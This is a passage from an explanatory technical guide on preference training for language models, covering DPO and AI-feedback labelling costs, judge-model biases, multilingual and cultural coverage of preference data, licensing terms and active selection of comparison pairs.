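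The table gives length-corrected win rates against a model trained only with SFT. The first number in each cell is for SFT and DPO, and the second is for the four-way ranking. A win rate below 50 means the additional training made the answers worse.

| Language | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8 / 64.2 | 60.2 / 62.5 | 55.7 / 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 57.9 / 63.8 | 59.2 / 68.0 | 56.0 / 66.8 |
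| Korean | 54.3 / 63.0 | 65.0 / 68.5 | 51.5 / 62.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 / 44.1 | 46.2 / 61.8 | 28.0 / 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.9 / 37.5 | 34.8 / 53.9 | 24.6 / 48.7 |

DPO helped in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. However, Mistral's 51.5% in Korean could be chance, since there were only about 800 test questions. In Swahili and Bengali, DPO made all three models worse. Lee and colleagues think the models knew too little of these languages for the training to be stable. This is plausible, because DPO can shift probability to text that no labeller has reviewed, and although most of that text is fluent in English, much of it may not be in a language the model barely knows.

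The four-way ranking repaired the damage for Llama 3 but not for Llama 2, which remained below 50% in both languages. An earlier paper from the same group, *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that SFT and DPO on translated data transferred weakly without a special objective.

These numbers come from a judge model, also a version of GPT-5, and no native speakers checked them. A reward model's results were partly different. On another set of prompts, it scored Llama 3's Swahili answers higher after DPO than after SFT alone, while the judge had rated the SFT answers higher. Two automatic measures can therefore give opposite results in the cases where a group most needs to know whether training helped.

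Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in eleven languages, one at a time, and tested each in all eleven. Much of the improvement carried over, especially between languages with plenty of data. Swahili and Telugu gained less from training in other languages and more from their own data. English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, for example, Bengali transferred best to Chinese.

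A group can try English preference data first if its model already writes the target language well. If it doesn't, the group should probably improve the model's command of the language before spending anything on comparisons.

### A fluent model from a clumsy judge

Norwegian falls between these cases. It has about five million speakers and several models pretrained on Norwegian text, but no instruction dataset written by native speakers. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) briefly trained one of these models on 1,000 English demonstrations to teach it to answer questions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian responses. A judge model scored each response, using a good English answer to the same prompt as a guide.

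For comparison, they trained the same model by SFT on machine-translated answers. Five native speakers compared the responses for fluency and preferred the reinforcement-learning model to the SFT model in 67.5% of pairings, counting ties as half, and to the judge model in 91.8%. The team tried eight judge models with very different command of written Norwegian, and the trained models were about equally fluent. The model trained only on its own text, so it didn't copy the judge's clumsy phrasing.

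Samuel and colleagues add the condition that the judge has to understand the language. They didn't really test this, because even their weakest judge answered 86% of the questions in a Norwegian reading test correctly. The result is therefore more useful for languages that large models can read but not write well than for languages they can't read. Native speakers assessed only fluency, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have agreed with the judge about which answers were helpful.

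The method also requires a model already pretrained on the language. Publicly funded researchers had pretrained one for Norwegian, but many languages with far more speakers have none. Pretraining a model costs much more than running DPO with LoRA.

### Hospitals, courts and other expert bodies

Hospitals and courts employ the experts they need, but those experts have little time to spare. Suppose five physicians each spend an hour a week on comparisons that take five minutes each. Together they produce 60 a week, so a set of 1,000 takes about four months. By then the hospital may want a newer model, for which the comparisons are less useful. The comparisons also reflect the habits of five colleagues in one hospital, who may share views that other physicians would dispute.

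The prompts are a separate difficulty. The most realistic ones come from patient records or case files, which are usually confidential. Sending them to a vendor's annotators or to a judge model on another company's servers may require consent, a special contract or the removal of identifying details, and is sometimes illegal. Confidentiality also often prevents two hospitals from pooling their cases to halve the cost, as two libraries could do with their notices. Even sharing a trained model can be risky, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

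One advantage of DPO for these organizations is that it can train a model of moderate size on a single graphics card, so the records, responses and labels never have to leave the building. The hospital can also have its staff write invented cases, which are safe to share but may leave out the complications that make real cases hard.

AI feedback is a less certain substitute here than in general chat. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, says that leading models are now good enough as judges for most purposes, unless a task involves substantial private information not on the public internet. That exception fits much of what a hospital or court would want a model to learn, such as local procedures. A judge model may have been trained on medical textbooks but not on a particular hospital's reasons for departing from them.

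It is hard to say how few expert comparisons are enough, because the range of 1,000 to 10,000 examples for a narrow task comes from experiments where annotators needed no professional expertise. Medicine and law could need fewer if experts agree closely, or more if the model lacks the underlying knowledge, since comparisons are a poor way to teach it.

### Whose preferences spread

Groups that can't collect comparisons use those that others have published, so a small number of datasets influence many models. UltraFeedback is the clearest case, and Lambert credits it with starting the wave of interest in DPO. Researchers studying what makes preference data useful also depend on it. Guo and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all drew their prompts or pairs from it, as did Lee and colleagues for their translations. Developers who keep its original labels are training on GPT-4's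 preferences.

Reward models concentrate preferences even further. Zhang and colleagues ranked responses in seven languages with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and Lee and colleagues used the same model to score their results. The Skywork project reported fewer than 20 trained annotators, though judge models also supplied many of its labels. Those few people's decisions about what counts as a good answer have now helped shape models in languages they may not speak.

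Human datasets also differ in how many people contributed to them. The table's counts come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the Meta study that produced the Community Alignment dataset. PRISM is an earlier dataset with participants in 75 countries.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 169,352 | 115 | About 1,470 | 0% |
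| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | About 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | About 65 | 66% |

Even PRISM, which covers 75 countries, drew more than 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Community Alignment covers only five countries, though it is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each.

People don't all want the same things, so a small pool of annotators can do harm. Before collecting the dataset, the Meta team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers written to reflect different values. Some answers were secular and others traditional, and some stressed personal autonomy while others stressed security. For example, a reply to someone who mentions a loss might draw on faith or say only that healing takes time.

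Every country had many people on each side of both divides. The team gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and in English almost all the answers were secular and favoured autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. Because views varied so much within each country, hiring annotators in more countries would solve only part of the problem. A group also needs to know which people in its own country it wants the model to serve.

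Hiring more varied annotators doesn't help if the responses are all alike. When the models wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. An annotator who wants a traditional answer can't choose one if the set doesn't include it, and DPO can't learn a preference that no pair contains. The team confirmed this with PRISM's prompts by having a judge model label responses according to one value at a time, then training models on those labels. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, DPO barely moved the model towards the intended value.

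The remedy costs almost nothing. The researchers asked a single model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and fine-tuned models then beat their original versions roughly 70 to 90% of the time when judged on the intended value. The same judge model did the labelling and the testing, so these figures show that the preference had become learnable but don't measure whether people liked the results. A library could do the same by asking a model for one curt notice and one warm one before it pays anybody to compare them.

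Agarwal and colleagues found a way to represent more countries without hiring annotators there. They used the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned representative samples in 92 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that matched the person's views and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs, all in English.

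The team then used DPO to train a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries. Training moved the models' answers 16 to 28% closer to a published profile of the country's culture. Human evaluators thought the new answers more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. The human ratings probably exaggerate the everyday difference, because evaluators saw only the prompts on which the models' scores differed most.

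The five models trained with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles, compared with 30% when the team used SFT instead. This may be partly because DPO tends to exaggerate majority preferences, so what most people in every country prefer would obscure the differences between countries.

Faithful representation can also be unwelcome. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the pairs train the model to agree. A model that treats every Indian user as if they held the average Indian's values is stereotyping. Deciding what to do about these problems requires judgement from the people affected, which neither a survey nor a larger dataset can supply.

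A judge model trained on one group's preferences may also be poorly suited to label for another group. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model before and after preference training. After training, the model's internal representations of PRISM's chosen and rejected responses were closer together. The paper interprets this as support for the concern, but the evidence is indirect because representations can move closer together and still be easy to tell apart.

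### The case that the barrier has already fallen

Lambert is more hopeful. A label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent, so 10,000 labels cost under $100. He argues that this opened preference training to many people who had been priced out, and he advises beginners to try AI feedback first. Published recipes support his view. The Allen Institute used DPO for Olmo 3 and Hugging Face used it for SmolLM 3, and anyone can study how they did it.

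Lambert is right about DPO itself. A student with a rented graphics card can now run experiments that once required a contract with a data vendor, and model-generated labels may be good enough for general chat in English. Lambert also reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. These companies can get model labels more cheaply than anyone and still pay for human ones, which suggests that human labels offer something more, though the practice could also be habit.

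He describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and synthetic data as consistent but biased. More labels can average out noise, but they reinforce bias. This makes cheap labels least helpful to the groups with the fewest alternatives. A team working in Swahili can buy 10,000 model labels for the price of a textbook, but it needs Swahili speakers to check whether the model judged the answers correctly. The Norwegian team trained its model without human comparisons, but it still had to pay five people for 15 to 20 hours each to evaluate the model's Norwegian.

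## Can a model's judgements replace human ones?

For short English texts such as summaries and chat replies, a capable judge model can label pairs about as usefully as crowdworkers, at around a hundredth of the price. But its labels carry its biases, and buying more labels doesn't remove them. Model labels therefore make the most sense when the budget is small and the judge performs well in the subject and language.

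### How a judge model labels a pair

If the library wants preference pairs but can't pay labellers, it can start by having a model write two notices for each prompt. Ideally, this is the model it plans to train, so that the pairs are on-policy.

It then writes instructions for the judge model, followed by the request and the two notices, marked 1 and 2. The instructions should state the criteria, for example that a notice must give the closing time and leave out anything readers don't need. If they only ask which notice is better, the judge can only apply whatever its own training favoured. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers replaced a bare question about summaries with definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage. The judge's agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.4%, and to 78.0% when it also had to explain its reasoning before answering. Even small gains like this may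 matter, because in 59% of comparisons people preferred summaries from a model trained on the 78.0% labels to those from one trained on the 76.1% labels.

Judge models often favour a response because of where it appears, so the library should ask twice, with the notices in the opposite order the second time. If the judge reports probabilities, the library can average them:

$$\bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(q + a) + \sigma(q - a)\big]$$

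Here $q$ is how strongly the judge prefers the short notice on its merits, and $a$ is the advantage it gives to whichever notice comes first. The average is above one half exactly when $q$ is positive, so the order can't decide the winner. For example, if a judge gives the short notice an 80% chance when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the short notice wins. If the library had asked only once, with the short notice second, the long one would have won.

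If a judge gives only a verdict, and its verdicts contradict each other when the two responses swap positions, the pair is a tie. The library drops ties because they have no chosen response, which can waste many pairs when the judge is weak. In the Google experiments, the largest judge picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

Developers can also collect many votes on each pair and use the majority verdict. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes per pair in random order and dropped the 0.7% of pairs whose votes split evenly. To get different votes from one model, a developer has to add randomness to its answers, which can make them worse. When the Google team averaged 16 randomised judgements, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness. Averaging four judgements produced about the same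 agreement as averaging 16.

### From a written constitution to a public dataset

The earliest documented large-scale use of this procedure was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in 2022. As Lambert describes it, people wrote a list of principles, which Anthropic called a constitution. Anthropic gave a model some of these principles with a prompt and two answers, and the model chose the answer that better fit the principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of these labels and human ones. The same work introduced the name *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

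*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) brought AI feedback to people outside the large companies. It contains 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool included models of several sizes from the same family, so that a family's style would sometimes go with good answers and sometimes with bad ones.

GPT-4 read the four answers to each prompt together and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used written definitions of the scores and gave its reasons. Comparing the scores produced about 340,000 preference pairs.

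To check the labels, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets of human choices. It predicted 66.8% of the choices on average, while the best earlier open reward model with results on all four datasets predicted 60.1%. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised the average to 71.0%, but three of the added datasets came from the same sources as three of the tests, and the human comparisons made almost no difference on the fourth test.

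### The same responses with different labels

The cleanest test of a judge model is to keep the responses fixed and change only who labels them. The Google team did this with Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. They trained one set of reward models on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, used reinforcement learning to train small versions of PaLM 2 against each set, and had people judge the results.

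| Measure | Human labels (%) | Model labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the SFT model | 73 | 71 |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the SFT model | 64 | 63 |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 76 | 88 |
| Summaries: human choices the reward model predicted | 79.3 | 74.2 |
| Helpful dialogue: human choices the reward model predicted | 76.0 | 67.8 |

In direct comparisons, people had no significant preference between models trained on human labels and models trained on another model's labels, for either summaries or helpfulness. On harmlessness, the models trained on model labels did better.

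The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well than those trained on human labels, but the models fine-tuned with them were just as good. One likely reason is that the reward models trained on human labels learned from the same pool of people who supplied the test labels. They could learn that pool's habits, which raises their test scores without necessarily improving the summaries.

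The judge was much larger than the model in training, so it may have passed on some of its greater competence. But a model trained with a judge of its own size still had a 68% win rate against the SFT model on summaries. The experiment used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, although the comparisons serve the same purpose in both. This is good evidence that model labels can replace crowdworkers' labels for general English text.

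The team estimated that a GPT-4 label cost 6 cents, including a second judgement with the responses in swapped order, compared with 67 cents for a human label. Model labels have since become so much cheaper that it makes more sense for a buyer to compare what the same money achieves with each kind of label than to compare equal numbers of labels.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference pairs. They trained the base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts, using SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the pairs.

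For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters played invented personas, such as an engineer or a film-maker, to write prompts, and also wrote two responses to each prompt. Qwen3 32B chose between them. Filters for repetition, length and formatting removed about half of the raw text. The human helpfulness pairs came from three public datasets, and the human summary pairs from OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit posts.

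The team priced a human pair at $1.30, a synthetic helpfulness pair at $0.0102 and a synthetic summary pair at $0.0194, so $100 buys 76 human pairs, about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs or about 5,200 synthetic summary pairs. The team set budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both human and synthetic data, plus a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs. The judge model gpt-oss-20b compared the trained models' responses with reference responses on 2,048 test prompts per task.

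Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which it levelled off. Human data did no better than synthetic data at any budget where both were tested. On helpfulness, models trained on human data from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting point up to $1,000. At $13,000, they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with human ones.

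In one case, training on just 230 human pairs halved the win rate of Qwen, which could already summarise before any fine-tuning.

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41 |
| 76 | $100 | 33 |
| 230 | $300 | 20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53 |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset can damage an ability the model already has, and that improving the ability takes more data. The other two models could barely summarise at first, so there was little for training to damage. A group that starts from a capable model should test it before and after training on a few hundred pairs, whether humans or a model labelled them.

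The worst human source was the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which labels a Reddit comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Training on these pairs made all three models less helpful. Using only pairs with large score differences from four question-and-answer forums, and only one pair per post, didn't solve the problem. A comment can score highly because it is funny, and forum comments aren't written like an assistant's answers. The Google team also found no meaningful gain from this dataset, with either human or model labels.

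Mixing human and synthetic pairs didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on each mixture, with 95 to 99% of the money going to human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even 5% of the budget bought nearly seven synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one. In almost every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, Llama's mixtures scored between 52 and 56%, below either source alone. The Google team also combined labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Neither team tried having people label only selected pairs.

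### The price of 32 votes

Nearly all the money for synthetic data went on voting. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, or 98.5% of the total. For summaries the share was 99.4%. With one vote per pair instead of 32, a helpfulness pair would have cost

$$\frac{\$15.56 + \$1{,}052.67/32}{105{,}128} \approx \$0.0005$$

and a summary pair about $0.0007. The whole set of about 105,000 helpfulness pairs would then have cost less than $50.

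The extra votes changed few labels. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have given a different label about 8% of the time. If those differences were random errors, the formula for label noise implies that the team would need about 1.4 times as many pairs to compensate, but each pair would cost about 1/22 as much. For summaries, a single vote would differ from the majority 12% of the time, so the team would need about 1.7 times as many pairs, each at 1/27 of the cost.

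A sensible compromise is two votes, one in each order, which would cost about $0.0008 per helpfulness pair. The savings could pay for a better judge, which would likely help more than 30 more votes from the same one.

### How far to trust the comparison

The conclusion that synthetic data wins at low budgets doesn't depend much on the price of human labels. Banerjee and colleagues got the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. If 10,000 human pairs had to fit into a $400 budget, each could cost no more than 4 cents, far below any realistic wage for careful reading. (A group that can use a published human dataset pays nothing for the labels, so the comparison matters mainly for new data.)

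It is less clear how much human data it takes to catch up with synthetic data. On helpfulness, the team tested only 769 and 10,000 human pairs. With 3,000 or 5,000 pairs, human data might have passed the best result from synthetic data.

A more serious problem is that the human and synthetic pairs also differed in their prompts and responses. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. The test's reference summaries came from the same dataset as the human training pairs, so a model that learned to imitate the chosen summaries perfectly would tie with the references and score about 50%. Qwen's 53% and Llama's 59% are not far above that. The human data may have fallen short because its summaries were old, even if the labels were good.

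The synthetic responses were also close to on-policy for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models being trained, because a fine-tuned version of that model generated them. The human pairs contained responses from unrelated systems. This difference may have made the synthetic data more effective, though Qwen and Olmo also learned quickly from it.

The test probably favoured synthetic data in other ways too. The synthetic conversations copied the format and typical length of Anthropic's dataset, which also supplied the helpfulness test, while HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long on average. For summaries, the evaluation judge's instructions shared several criteria and some wording with the labelling judge's, whereas the human labellers had worked from different instructions.

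A model judged which output won each comparison, and two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. These checks give no sign that the model judged badly, but with only 50 comparisons per task, each figure could be off by more than ten points. A second judge model agreed with the first on 84% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66% of the summaries, so the summary results are less certain.

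The study is good evidence that a group with a few hundred dollars should try synthetic pairs before paying for human ones, at least for ordinary English tasks. The team never had people and a model label the same responses, so the study only weakly supports the claim that human judgement is worth less than a model's.

### What judge models get wrong

The choice of judge matters more than a simple agreement figure suggests. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. The table shows six of the models. MT-Bench consists of human preferences between chat responses, while JudgeBench items have objectively correct labels. Position bias is how far the win share of the response shown first is from one half.

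| Judge | Price per million input tokens | Agreement, MT-Bench (%) | Agreement, JudgeBench (%) | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 84.9 | 96.4 | 0.038 |
| gpt-oss 120B | $0.15 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.90 | 84.1 | 66.4 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | $0.20 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 0.192 |

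The six judges look almost interchangeable on chat preferences, but on questions with a right answer, the best are nearly always correct and the worst are wrong about a third of the time. Price is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy, since gpt-oss 120B did far better on these questions than GPT-4o at a small fraction of the price. A group should therefore test a judge on the kind of task the group needs judged.

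Even 85% agreement on MT-Bench is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. The judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.5. On a balanced choice between two options, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.7, so chance explains only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from pairs that people called ties, which the agreement figure leaves out.

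Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the questions, yet both had a strong position bias. The high agreement among Banerjee and colleagues' 32 votes therefore shows that the labels were stable, but not that people would have chosen the same responses.

The evidence on whether model judges favour longer responses is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five and found that most favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. The tests used different material and may have measured length bias differently. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on synthetic data won more often with shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain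 their lead.

Judges may also favour models trained on answers from the judge itself or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers and had all three larger models judge the students. Their score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that average, so the score is 20%.

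The bias score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral 7B was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when a model closely related to each generator judged the answers, and to 2.8% when an older related model did. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no effect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' text, so the bias seems to come from shared style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

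The bias was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the larger models labelled pairs for DPO but didn't write the responses. A model therefore seems to pick up less of a judge's style from its labels than from responses it wrote. Still, a group should test its model with a judge from a different family from both the generator and the labeller. Banerjee and colleagues did this in their main evaluation, using an OpenAI model to test data from a Llama-based generator and a Qwen labeller.

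### Why more labels stop helping

A simple calculation shows how a biased judge can be better than people at a small budget and worse at a large one. Suppose 60% of readers prefer short notices, but the judge picks the short one 65% of the time. If $b$ is the gap between the judge and the readers, here 0.05, then the expected squared error in estimating the readers' preference from $n$ labels is roughly

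$$b^2 + \frac{0.24}{n}$$

The second term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of labels grows, while the first term stays the same. For people who represent the readers and answer accurately, $b$ is zero. An unlimited number of this judge's labels is therefore only as informative as about 100 human comparisons. That figure would be about 600 with a gap of two points and about 2,400 with a gap of one point. A model has to learn many preferences, so beating a good judge can take thousands of human comparisons.

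The generator also sets a limit, because the judge can only choose between the responses it gets. Every synthetic example in Banerjee and colleagues' data came from one small model, and they think later examples probably added little that was new. In some cases, more training did harm. When the budget for synthetic data rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Counting unfinished answers costs nothing and can give a useful warning, but a steady count doesn't rule out other problems.

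A stronger generator, or several different ones as in UltraFeedback, would probably raise the limit. Banerjee and colleagues tested neither, so their results may understate what synthetic data can do with the better models now available.

### Specialist fields and smaller languages

The experiments by Banerjee and colleagues and the Google team used English and tasks that need no professional training, so they can't show whether a judge would do as well on a treatment plan or a court filing. The Google team advises extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, and considers carefully trained human experts the gold standard in those fields. The JudgeBench results support that caution, because judges that look equally good on chat can differ by 30 points on tasks where an answer has to be correct.

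Judge models are also less consistent in languages with little training data, so speakers of the language still have to check a sample of the labels. A group working in such a language can easily afford one or more strong judges, because 5,000 pairs with two votes each take only 10,000 judgements.

### Licences and terms of service

The right to run a model doesn't always include the right to train another model on its outputs. Commercial providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have had terms that restrict using outputs to develop competing models. The wording differs between providers and changes over time, and it may be unclear whether a small specialised model counts as a competitor. A group should read the terms in force when it generates its labels, keep a copy and ask the provider about anything unclear.

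If a dataset contains a model's outputs, its licence may not settle what the model's provider allows. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses and scores from GPT-4, so downloading the finished dataset doesn't necessarily avoid the question.

Open models also come with licence conditions. The generator in Banerjee and colleagues' study is under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which lets people train other models on the generator's outputs but requires any such model they distribute to have a name beginning with "Llama". The personas came from a collection licensed only for non-commercial use, so the team plans to release its synthetic pairs under the same restriction. A company that wanted to sell a model trained on such pairs would first have to replace the personas.

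The labelling and evaluation judges, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, are both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and doesn't restrict what people do with the outputs.

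## Where should a small number of human labels go?

A group that trains mainly on model labels may have money for a few hundred human comparisons. It can spend them on the training pairs that look most informative, on correcting a judge model's mistakes, or on testing the finished model. The case for testing is strongest, because without human verdicts the group can't tell how far the judge's biases have distorted the result. Correcting the judge's mistakes looks promising, but the method described below used thousands of human labels. The evidence on choosing informative pairs is mixed, with two studies from 2026 reaching nearly opposite conclusions.

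### Which pairs are informative?

*Active selection* works in rounds. The developer generates many more candidate pairs than it has the budget to label and scores each one by how much the model would probably learn from a label. People label the highest-scoring pairs, then the developer trains the model on those labels and rescores the remaining pairs. Preference variance can serve as a score for prompts, but most methods also choose which responses to compare.

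Many scoring rules look for uncertainty, and a pair can be uncertain in two ways. The model may have seen little like it, which makes the estimated gap between the two responses imprecise. Or the estimate may be precise and close to zero, so that the responses are nearly tied. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the two. They put a confidence interval around the estimated gap and calculate how far it would have to shrink before it excluded zero:

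$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D - |\hat{g}|$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gap and $D$ is half the width of the interval. Suppose one library notice scores 3 points higher than another, give or take 2. The interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear and the remaining uncertainty is −1. A second pair with a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5, has a remaining uncertainty of 0.3. The rule picks the second pair, although the first pair's interval is four times as wide.

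In theory, this can save many labels. One of their examples has $d$ separate preferences to learn, all strong except one, which has strength $\varepsilon$. A rule based only on the width of the intervals needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 preferences and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels for the width-only rule and 200 for theirs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The width-only rule uses most of its labels to measure the 99 strong preferences as precisely as the weak one.

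The proof assumes fixed features and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhao and Jun aim for a reward model that orders every pair correctly, and they leave open how this affects a language model trained with it. People are probably slowest and least consistent on near-ties, and a user loses little if the reward model gets them wrong.

### Pairs unlike the earlier ones

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, designed a rule specifically for DPO. It gives the highest score to pairs that would change the model in ways that earlier pairs did not:

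$$\text{score}(x, y_1, y_2) = \big\| g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2) \big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the model's own score for a response, where the score is $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio. The matrix $V$ adds up the gradient differences of all the pairs selected so far, and measuring length with $V^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions those pairs already cover. For example, after ten labelled pairs that compare a short notice with a long one, an eleventh such pair gets a low selection score, while a pair that compares a warm notice with a curt one gets a high score.

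A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. The team therefore computes gradients only for LoRA's thin matrices and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. It also rescales the gradients to the same magnitude so that response length doesn't affect the selection.

In each round of the experiments, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences labelled 50 of them. The team tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. Lin and colleagues report consistently higher average rewards than with random selection or two earlier rules, though in one setting the methods finished with similar rewards. The team also used a reward model to score the results, on 100 prompts per task. The experiments therefore measure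 how quickly a model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly, which may differ from how quickly it learns to write responses that people prefer.

### Typical but different responses

A simpler approach needs no labels or gradients to make its choice. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024), a model writes up to 128 responses to a prompt, and a labeller sees only two of them. The method picks the two responses that maximise

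$$\bar{u}(y_1) + \bar{u}(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2)$$

where $u$ is the similarity of two texts according to a small language model and $\bar{u}(y)$ is a response's average similarity to the others. The first two terms favour typical responses, because text that resembles many other samples tends to be of good quality. The last term keeps the two apart. From 128 library notices, the method might pick a typical short one and a typical long one instead of two short ones that differ by a comma.

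Jinnai and Honda trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, using a reward model as the labeller. With random pairs, the model beat its SFT version on 57 to 58% of test prompts. With selected pairs and $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 1, it beat the SFT version on 60%. Measured with a second automatic evaluator, the gain was only about one point. With $\lambda$ at zero, the win rate fell to 55%, lower than with random pairs, because nothing kept the two responses from being nearly the same.

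The study also compared ways of spreading the labels over prompts. When the reward model scored all 128 responses to only one prompt in 64, the win rate was 53%. Scoring two responses to every prompt required the same number of judgements and did better. On a dataset of helpful conversations, however, scoring eight responses to a quarter of the prompts worked well, so the best division depends on the task.

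### Thirty models of unequal quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) selected from a much wider range of responses. They had 30 open models from 12 families answer the prompts in UltraFeedback. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

The team estimates each response's quality by passing it through a frozen language model and feeding the resulting features to an *ensemble*, a set of small networks that each produce a score. The networks start from different random weights, so their scores tend to agree on familiar kinds of response and differ on unfamiliar ones. The average of the scores is the estimate, and their spread measures the uncertainty and gives an upper and a lower bound. A rule then picks two of the 30 responses, a judge labels the pair, and the ensemble trains on all the labels so far before the next batch of prompts.

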